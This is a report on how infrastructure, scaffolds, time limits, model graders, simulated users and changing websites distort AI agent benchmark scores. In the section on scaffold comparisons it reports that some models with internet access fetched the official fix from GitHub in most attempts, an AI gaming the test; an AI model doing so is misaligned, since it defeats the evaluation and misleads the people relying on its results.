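Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks failed because a container crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Container systems have two memory settings, a guaranteed amount that the system reserves in advance and a ceiling above which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both. If that figure is 2 GB and the agent's program normally needs 1.8 GB but briefly takes 2.1 GB while loading a file, the system kills the container and the attempt fails, even if the program was correct. The company that runs containers for the official leaderboard tolerates such brief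 excesses.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports results for six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended resources and 0.5 percent with no limit. The score did not differ significantly between the strict and threefold settings (p = 0.40), but it was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

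Up to the threefold setting, extra memory seems to have mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points but the score rose by only about 2, because many of the agents whose containers crashed were not heading toward a correct solution anyway. Above the threefold setting, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes would explain less than half of that gain, even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents using methods that need a lot of memory.

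One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing many Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit. The choice of limit can therefore decide which of two models scores higher, because a tight limit favors agents that use little memory, while a generous one favors agents that make good use of large tools.

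The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. It reports no significance test for this gain. If the agent varied as much as the invented one in the previous section, the standard error would be about 0.94 points and the gain could be due to chance, although the score rose with each increase in memory.

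Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but did not test others rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks set a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task, far enough apart to prevent needless crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels are "within noise of each other". A ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount meets this test on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the test is easier to pass with fewer runs, because more noise hides a larger difference. Benchmark developers would do better to decide in advance how large a difference they can accept and run enough attempts to rule out anything larger.

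### Scaffolds and time limits

Researchers also compare scaffolds while keeping the model fixed. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested a general-purpose scaffold against specialised ones. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. The team ran each combination only once, so any single difference may be due to chance. But if the scaffolds were equally good, a result as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

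On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls a browser through an automation program, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues also report that GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracies were only two points apart. These agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

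Much larger gaps appeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with repaired tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's developers. At the standard time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and the smaller GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. An earlier abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re gives the largest drop as 29.9 points. When the team extended the time limits up to 32-fold, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini.

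Most of GPT 5.4 mini's failures in Terminus-2 were attempts that ran out of time, and many of them succeeded under the longer limit. If Terminus-2 had led the models to wrong solutions, they would have finished with wrong answers, and extra time would have made little difference. The effect is therefore, in the abstract's words, "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". The remaining 5 points could be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks. With one run each, two equally good agents like the invented one would often differ by that much.

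Time limits affect other scaffolds too. More than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18 percent in Google's Gemini CLI to 68 percent in Claude Code, though the models also differed between scaffolds. Even at the longest limits, when few attempts timed out apart from those of some small models, the agents still failed many tasks.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how fast the provider's servers respond. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. A limit on tokens or steps would avoid this problem but would no longer test whether an agent is fast enough for practical use.

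Differences in speed can also affect comparisons between scaffolds on public leaderboards. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 64.7 and 78.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the scaffold. The leaderboard's rules require every entry to keep the standard time limits, so some of the 13.7-point range may come from how fast each scaffold runs.

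### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

Most scaffold comparisons use one run of each model and scaffold combination, so they can't separate the effect of the scaffold from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs that had it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71 percent of their attempts.

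On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered the result on 13 percent of tasks, the same share as running the same agent again. Changing the model altered the result on 26 percent. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Liu and Han's results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a gap that remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

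Some combinations of model and scaffold did perform differently. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. With a higher maximum, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation that the length limit lowered the model's score in OpenCode, but the increase could still be chance (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks.

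Time limits may partly explain why these gaps are smaller than those on Terminal-Bench. On the larger task set, for example, none of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode reached the time limit, so a scaffold would not have lost points for being slow.

Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in score. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model and less than 10 percent more with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between the scaffolds OpenCode and Goose, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. The study used 50 tasks and two models. Its figures for Goose work out to about 750 tokens per turn with one model, which is surprisingly low for a scaffold that sends the growing conversation back to the model every turn. Goose may have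 counted tokens differently, so the true ratio could be much lower.

Score gaps were larger on GAIA's research questions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. On level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent in its best scaffold and 56 percent in its worst. These scores exclude attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

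Opus did worst with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It did better, by similar amounts, with a scaffold that has several roles and one that plans before it acts. Those two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser, so the tools may account for much of the gap. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower on level 1 with the scaffold that plans first than with the one that has several roles, even though both had the same tools. The way a scaffold organises the work therefore matters for at least some models.

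### Graders

A script can't always recognise a correct result on a web task, so researchers often use a language model to grade the record of an attempt. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared such models' grades with human judgements. Six agents attempted the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement.

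The graders agreed with people on 67 to 87 percent of tasks on average, depending on the method and the model behind it. Methods that used only the last screenshot missed important steps, while one that gave the model every screenshot overloaded it on long attempts. The team's own method, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The table shows success rates from the human judges and from WebJudge with two models.

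| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Changing only the model behind the grader lowered Browser Use's score from 40.1 to 26.0 percent. The graders' errors also differed between agents. People scored Operator 5 points higher than Claude Computer Use 3.7, but both versions of WebJudge scored it at least 11 points higher. A grader can therefore exaggerate the difference between two agents even if it agrees with people on more than 80 percent of tasks.

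GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed on 18.6 percent of Browser Use's tasks, and the success rate GPT-4o gave the agent was 10.1 points higher than the human judges' rate. GPT-4o must therefore have counted about 14 percent of all tasks as successes when the human judges counted them as failures, and about 4 percent as failures when the human judges counted them as successes.

Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the same attempts three times at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the success rates averaged 1.1 points and was at most 1.8. If verdicts vary independently from task to task, this means two gradings of the same attempt disagree roughly 7 percent of the time. Averaging several gradings would reduce this variation but would not correct a grader that is consistently too generous.

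Scripts can also be wrong. Xue and colleagues cite results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent records that people have judged. On its WebArena tasks, people passed 55.1 percent of attempts by an agent based on Claude 3.7, but the official script passed only 30.8 percent. The script also put an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL ahead of one based on GPT-4o, while people put the Qwen agent 9 points behind.

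### Simulated customers

In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer, so changing that model changes the test even if the agent stays the same. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer on 115 retail tasks, with three runs each. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest gap, 8.9 points, would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but not after a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs of customer models.

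*UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a wider range for a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average reward varied from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated customer changed. In 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer failed a separate check of how faithfully it played its role. The most common fault was giving away information too early, which hardly affected the agent's success rate, so a normal score doesn't show that the customer was realistic.

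Seshadri and colleagues also asked people to play the customer, using 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. Because of how they selected the tasks, the agent's average success rate was 50 percent with a simulated customer, compared with 45.2 percent with participants in the United States. The agent did worse with people on moderately difficult tasks but better on the hardest ones, succeeding in 30.8 percent of attempts at tasks it had failed all five times with the simulated customer.

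Part of that last difference comes from the selection. If an agent has a one in ten chance of solving a task, it has a 59 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks with no successes are often easier than they look. Differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

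*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at the start and objected less when the agent made a mistake. The agent also succeeded more often with them. Using a more capable model did not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic.

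How much a simulated customer changes the agent's score depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. The rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, while the rates with separate batches of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. By this measure, the best simulated customers were almost as close to people as one batch of people was to another, even though they behaved differently from people.

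### Settings that teams rarely record

Some parts of a setup change without anyone deciding to change them. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test that gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. In another test, Microsoft wanted to know which cloud provider agents would choose on their own, but every file path contained the test account's name, "azureuser". The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the team could not tell whether the name had influenced it. Repeating the test under a neutral name would have helped the team find out.

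Microsoft also observed agents correcting errors as they wrote code, because an editor's checking tool reported mistakes immediately. A bare test container may lack that tool. These observations have no published scores, so they suggest what to test next but do not show how much any of these settings matters.

### Why the effects cannot be added

A well-controlled experiment can show that a factor affects the score in a particular setup. The size of the effect may be different in another setup, because factors interact. Suppose a team tests scaffolds A and B under a short and a long time limit. The interaction is the change in B's advantage over A:

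$$I = (s_{B,\text{long}} - s_{A,\text{long}}) - (s_{B,\text{short}} - s_{A,\text{short}})$$

The two effects can be added only if $I$ is zero. For GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench, with Terminus-2 as A and Codex as B, $I$ is about −20 points, because Codex's 20-point advantage disappeared under the long limit. If the extra time adds 5 points in Codex, it must add about 25 in Terminus-2. A team that starts with Terminus-2 and the short limit would then gain 20 points by switching to Codex or 25 by extending the time. Doing both would also gain 25 points, although the separate gains add up to 45.

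An interaction can even reverse the effect of a change. Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B normally writes before it answers. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. In Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, replacing the nano-agent scaffold with R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and lowered Devstral-2's by 28.6, so an average scaffold effect would not describe either model.

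Measuring an interaction takes four times as many runs as measuring a single effect of the same size. The estimate combines four average scores instead of two, which doubles its variance, so each of the four combinations needs twice as many runs. With the invented agent's spread, detecting a 2-point difference between two scaffolds takes 16 full runs in total, while detecting a 2-point interaction takes 64.

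Changing "one factor" can change many things at once. Replacing a scaffold, for example, changes the instructions, the tools, the method of shortening long conversations and the limits on response length. Finding out which of these mattered takes further experiments, such as Liu and Han's test of the longer response limit.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Because scaffolds affect models differently, researchers disagree about how to compare models. Kapoor and colleagues want the field to standardise its evaluation software. They found that, for seven of their nine benchmarks, nobody had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. When each company uses its own scaffold, a higher score may reflect better scaffold engineering rather than a better model.

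Critics of this approach reply that a common scaffold can favour some models. On Online Mind2Web, BrowserUse would help the Claude models and SeeAct would help OpenAI's. Training can make the problem worse. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. A score from one scaffold also shows only what the model can do in that scaffold, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

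Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists two leading models both in their own companies' scaffolds and in Terminus 2. In the company scaffolds, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1. In Terminus 2, Claude Fable 5 led by 80.4 to 78.2. Although the order reversed, neither gap clearly separates the models. Each score has an error margin of about 2 points, which is far larger than the first gap and about as large as the second.

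Testing every model in its best scaffold requires finding that scaffold, and models rarely get equal effort. According to Starace, the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and less on the others. When METR later tested GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it called its own connections to those products rough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. Reporting only the best score from five equally good scaffolds, each run once, also inflates the result. With the invented agent's spread, the inflation averages about 1.6 points.

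Vats and Golev propose ranking combinations of model and scaffold instead of models alone. Such a ranking suits a company choosing a product, especially if the company follows Microsoft's advice to test on the kind of machine its staff use. It does not show whether one model is better than another, which is the scientific question.

The best design for that question tests both models in at least two shared scaffolds, with repeated runs of every combination. Two scaffolds and eight runs of each combination would require 32 full runs, or about $23,000 on SWE-bench Verified if both models cost as much as Claude 5. If scores varied between runs as much as the invented agent's, this design would reliably detect an average difference of 1.4 points or more between the models on those tasks. It would also detect a change of 2.8 points or more in that difference from one scaffold to the other.

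## Measurements on live websites and on copies of them

A team can keep its test machine, scaffold and grader the same for months, but it can't stop a public website from changing. The owner may redesign a page between two runs, or start blocking agents during a run. Many researchers therefore test agents on copies of websites, which stay the same but may not behave like the originals.

### How a live website breaks an experiment

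Some tasks go out of date. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 public websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, such as finding a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024. Booking sites don't offer rooms for past dates, so later teams have to change the dates or drop the tasks.

In other tasks, the question still makes sense but the stored answer is wrong, so an agent that reads the page correctly still fails. *WebFovea* (2026) reports an agent's results on 100 tasks from another live benchmark, WebRetriever. In 13 of them, the stored answer no longer matched the website's data or relied on a different definition. For instance, scientists calculate a gas's global warming potential over either 20 or 100 years.

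Website redesigns can break graders that look for a particular button or page. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) built its grader around "key nodes", steps that every route to the goal must include, such as opening a film site's list of upcoming releases. It identified these steps by web address where possible, because addresses are less likely than buttons to change in a redesign. But site owners change addresses too, so Xue and colleagues consider this kind of grader unreliable.

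What a website shows also depends on where and when someone visits it. The sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and visitors from the European Union often have to dismiss a cookie notice before they can do anything else. The answer to a request for locksmiths who are "open now" depends on the hour and time zone.

Some of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on a virtual desktop computer, use outside services. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) leaves out eight tasks that need Google Drive, because Google accounts have become hard to use on a test machine. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers checked every OSWorld task and agreed that 295 could run without a live public service.

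Many websites also run software that tries to recognise automated visitors. It may block the page or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Whether an agent gets through depends partly on its browser and network address, so a site can block one laboratory and admit another. In May 2026, *PRO-CUA* (2026) dropped every WebVoyager task on Google, GitHub and Allrecipes because those sites demanded human verification. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues saw almost no bot checks on those three sites, but on Cambridge Dictionary 93 percent of attempts ended with the agent reporting one. The figure was at most 2.4 percent on any other WebVoyager site.

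Blocking also makes it harder to repeat runs, which is the usual way to deal with noisy scores. Thirty-two full runs of a 300-task benchmark mean 9,600 attempts on other people's websites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that bot checks became more frequent as one address sent more requests. On Online-Mind2Web, they allowed only one attempt at a time on each site, with a two-minute pause before the next.

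### How quickly tasks are lost

The best-known rates of task expiry come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks with saved copies of the pages. About a year after its release, Pan and colleagues checked 780 of the tasks on the live websites and found that 96, or 12 percent, had expired. They had already removed all tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, so the rate for the whole collection was probably higher. In 2025 Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and rejected 47 percent. Their broader definition included tasks whose recorded route through the website was out of date, even though another route might have worked, so the two figures don't show that tasks began to expire faster.

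Pan and colleagues also had to repair 18 of their own tasks within three months. If those came from the full set of 542, the rate was 3.3 percent a quarter, or about 13 percent a year, close to their first figure.

More recent rates vary widely. *WebHarbor* (2026), whose team rebuilt 153 websites, reports that 22 percent of WebVoyager tasks were outdated and that bot detection blocked 38 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

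| Benchmark | Source | Share of tasks lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (780 sampled) | Pan and colleagues | 12% | Expired after about a year |
| Mind2Web (650 sampled) | Xue and colleagues | 47% | Invalid, or recorded route out of date |
| WebVoyager | *WebHarbor* | 22% | Outdated |
| WebVoyager | Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 17% | Impossible, blocked or outdated wording |
| Online-Mind2Web | *WebHarbor* | 38% | Blocked |
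| Online-Mind2Web | Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 7% | On nine sites that usually blocked the agent |
| WebRetriever (100 tasks) | *WebFovea* | 16% | Site unreachable from the team's network |

Differences in definition probably do not explain the gap between 38 and 7 percent. Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded only whole sites, but on the sites they kept, they saw blocking in just 5 of 560 attempts. Differences in network, browser and pacing are more likely causes. A published blocking rate therefore depends on the laboratory's connection as much as on the benchmark.

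Some studies may also use exclusion lists that were drawn up earlier. *RMSWeb* (2026) excludes 55 WebVoyager tasks as outdated and beyond repair. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had already excluded 55 tasks from their own test as "impossible". Akkil and colleagues judged many of those to be difficult but not impossible.

### From 90 percent to 30

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates near 90 percent on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test whether web agents were that good. Of its 300 tasks, which cover 136 websites, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest are rewritten, borrowed from Pan and colleagues, or new. Agents started each task on a given website and were told not to use Google. Human judges put the success rate at 30 percent for Browser Use and 61 percent for OpenAI's Operator, far below the 89 and 87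 percent that developers had reported on WebVoyager.

One reason for the gap is that many WebVoyager tasks hardly require an agent. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that types one query into Google, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved about half of the easy tasks and 3 percent of the hard ones.

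Stricter grading also contributed to the fall from 89 to 30 percent. For their WebVoyager test, Browser Use's developers used an automatic grader and then reviewed by hand only the attempts it had marked as failed or unclear. Akkil and colleagues point out that this corrects grading errors that lower the score but not those that raise it. The published results do not separate the effect of grading from the effects of harder tasks and the ban on Google.

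Scores have risen considerably since then. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, tested their own web agents and one they built on GPT-5.4 in spring 2026. In the table, the WebVoyager scores come from each developer's own procedure, while an automatic grader, WebJudge with o4-mini, produced all the Online-Mind2Web scores.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89 | 26.0 |
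| Operator | 87 | 58.3 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Agent built on GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 83.4 |

From Operator to the GPT-5.4 agent, the WebVoyager score rose by 6 points and the Online-Mind2Web score by 25. The WebVoyager score was already close to its ceiling, so it had little room to rise. Part of the 25-point increase may come from changes in the websites and from Awadallah and colleagues' updates to time-sensitive tasks, but an increase this large on the same benchmark is good evidence that web agents improved.

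Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, wrote 420 tasks that each involve several live websites, such as comparing laptops across shops and then watching video reviews. In late 2025, the best of eight agents fully completed 8 percent. Graduate students given an hour per task completed only 10 percent, because missing a single requirement counts as failure. The low scores therefore reflect strict marking as well as weak agents.

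### The same agent under different rules

Published scores on the same benchmark often come from different tests. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven published WebVoyager evaluations. Only three named the country where the agent ran, and only three explained how they treated CAPTCHAs; those three counted them as failures. Some evaluations used human judges, and others used a model that saw between 1 and 15 screenshots. The developers of the agent Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

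Akkil and colleagues, most of whom work at Emergence AI, the maker of a rival web agent, then wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as failure. A script fills in the dates, so a hotel search, for example, always starts 20 days after the test. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the tester may repeat an attempt only if something outside the agent went wrong. Two people judged each attempt using written criteria and agreed 95.9 percent of the time.

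Operator scored 68.6 percent under these rules, 18 points below OpenAI's figure. Its success rate ranged from 35 percent on Booking.com to 100 percent on Apple's website.

The new tasks can explain only part of the gap. Akkil and colleagues considered about 15 percent of the original tasks too easy, because a model could probably answer them from memory or with one search. If Operator had solved all of those, its score on the rest would have been about 85 percent. About 10 percent of the tasks in the new version need deeper reasoning or more steps, and failing all of them would have lowered the score to about 76 percent. On these assumptions, about 8 of the 18 points come from something else, such as the grading, the rule about websites, or changes in the sites or in Operator. OpenAI's procedure is not known in enough detail to say which.

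Pham-Dinh and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because only the list of tasks differs. One of their agents scored 60.3 percent on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2 percent on the 536 that remained after they excluded those they judged impossible. The grader accepted the agent's attempts at 17 of the 107 excluded tasks, so either some of those tasks were possible or the grader was wrong. The 9-point gain is larger than many differences between published agents. On Online-Mind2Web, the same agent gained only 0.4 points from the exclusions.

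### Saved pages and self-hosted websites

The oldest way to keep a website from changing between tests is to save its pages. Mind2Web does this, and its grader checks whether the agent predicts the next action a person took. The agent cannot explore because only the saved pages are available, and the grader may count a valid alternative route as wrong.

Pan and colleagues compared saved pages with live websites on 40 tasks. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, got 44.3 percent of steps right and GPT-4 got 28.4 percent. On the live websites, GPT-4 reached 41.1 percent of the key nodes and MindAct reached 25.5 percent. The order reversed, although the two tests measure different things and 40 tasks is a small sample. MindAct completed four tasks on the saved pages and three on the live websites, while GPT-4 went from two to four.

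On WebArena's self-hosted sites, an agent can explore freely, log in and make changes, and the tester can then restore the original state. The main drawback is limited variety. WebArena covers only a few kinds of website, while Online-Mind2Web covers 136 real websites.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebForge* that self-hosted sites also lack pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections, and argue that this makes agents look more robust than they are. Kara, Faisal and Nath tested this idea in *WAREX* by adding network faults, changes to the sites and malicious pop-ups to three existing benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager, and found that success rates fell significantly.

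WebForge builds this kind of disturbance into websites that language models generate. One model plans a task, a second builds the site, a third adds advertisements, cookie notices and delays, and a fourth follows the intended solution in a browser to check that it works. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check. Each site is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server, so other teams can easily reproduce the environment. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.9 percent overall and 58.0 percent on the hardest third of tasks. The sites are not copies of particular websites, so these scores cannot be compared with scores on live originals.

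### How well copies match the originals

WebHarbor provides the most direct comparison. Over about five months, 57 contributors used coding agents to rebuild every website in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Each copy contains only the pages and data that its tasks need, along with plausible wrong choices. People checked every copy in two or three rounds. These checks were necessary because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 14 had faults such as buttons that did nothing, and 13 had visual errors such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions.

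The team tested four agents on the copies of WebVoyager's sites and compared the results with scores on the live benchmark.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

The order is the same in both columns, which *WebHarbor* presents as strong consistency. But with only four agents, an unrelated test would produce the same order one time in 24. The correlation between the scores is 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.7 to nearly 1. The gaps between agents also changed, with GPT-5.1 more than 10 points behind Qwen3-VL-235B on the live sites and less than 2 points behind on the copies. A team checking whether one of these two models was much better would have reached different conclusions from the two tests.

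*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on the copies to the absence of blocking and outdated content. For Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking is a doubtful explanation, because its live score of 52.6 also appears in a table that leaves out blocked attempts. The copies may be easier, since a shop with a limited catalogue offers fewer ways to get lost. Testing the same agents on both versions within one week, and counting only tasks that were still valid and accessible, would help determine why the scores differ.

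Training results provide indirect evidence that the copies resemble real sites. The team trained a small model on the copies and tested it on live websites, where it scored 81.2 percent on WebVoyager and 70.4 percent on Online-Mind2Web. A model that started from the same weights but trained on live sites scored 74.1 and 67.0 percent. Another team measured the second model's scores earlier, so changes in the websites may explain some of the difference, but skills learned on the copies clearly carried over to live sites.

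Researchers can also use copies to test tasks that require an account. The WebHarbor team gave four small models 226 WebArena tasks, first with automatic login and then with only a username and password. All four scored 1.8 to 4.9 points lower when they had to log in themselves. But the copies use fixed substitutes for some live maps and stock tickers, and none has the personalised pages that a real shop builds for each customer.

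WebHarbor's own test is nearly too easy for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7 percent of the 306 tasks when graded by scripts and 95.4 percent when graded by a model-based judge. The 8.7-point gap between the two graders is larger than the 4.6 points left to gain on the judge's scale.

### Old page designs served on purpose

A fixed copy shows how an agent performs on one version of a website, but not how it would perform after a redesign. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, modelled on different periods of web design. The oldest versions have long pages with no table of contents, and sometimes put the search box at the bottom. One of the newer versions has pop-up advertisements. The tasks and data are the same in every version, so any systematic difference in the score comes from the design.

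The effect depended on how the agent saw the page. Qwen3-VL 8B scored between 2.6 and 21.4 percent across the six versions when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. When it read the page's code or a text outline, its best and worst scores differed by only 7 to 8 points. Some of that range is probably chance. Each score covers three runs of 103 tasks, and if the model varied as much as the invented agent in the earlier calculations, six equally hard versions would differ by 4 to 5 points from best to worst.

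Agents trained on only one design did worse on others. Qwen3 4B, trained only on the oldest design, scored 23.0 percent there, and its score fell with each newer design, reaching 9.7 percent on the fifth. When trained on five designs, it scored about 30 percent on all six, including the one it had not seen. People scored about 97 percent on average.

Of these experiments, only this one isolates the effect of a redesign, and it suggests that a live score can drop sharply even when the agent and the questions stay the same. It is less clear how large such drops are for leading agents, because all the models tested had between 4 and 12 billion parameters and most solved under a third of the tasks. Real redesigns are also usually smaller than a jump between decades, and they often change the content too.

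### How to test on live sites anyway

Some teams keep testing on the live web because they want to know how agents perform on the websites people use. They can't make the test strictly repeatable, but they can remove some avoidable differences.

Updating dates is the most common step, and the method affects how many steps a task takes. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved WebVoyager's 2023 and 2024 dates forward by three years and kept the month. An agent tested in January then has to click through more of a booking calendar to reach December than one tested in November. *Emergence WebVoyager* uses relative dates, which keep the time between the test and the booking constant.

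When a website blocks an agent, the rule for excluding or repeating the task shouldn't depend on whether the agent succeeded. Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded an Online-Mind2Web site only if at least half of all attempts there ended at a bot check, and they never excluded single attempts. Awadallah and colleagues ran every benchmark through a commercial browser service, then repeated only the blocked tasks without it. Repeating blocked tasks doesn't favour the agent as long as the team can recognise blocking reliably. If ordinary failures also get a second attempt, the result moves from pass@1 towards pass@2. *WebGym* (2026) uses a language model to separate blocking from the agent's own errors, which adds another grader that can be wrong.

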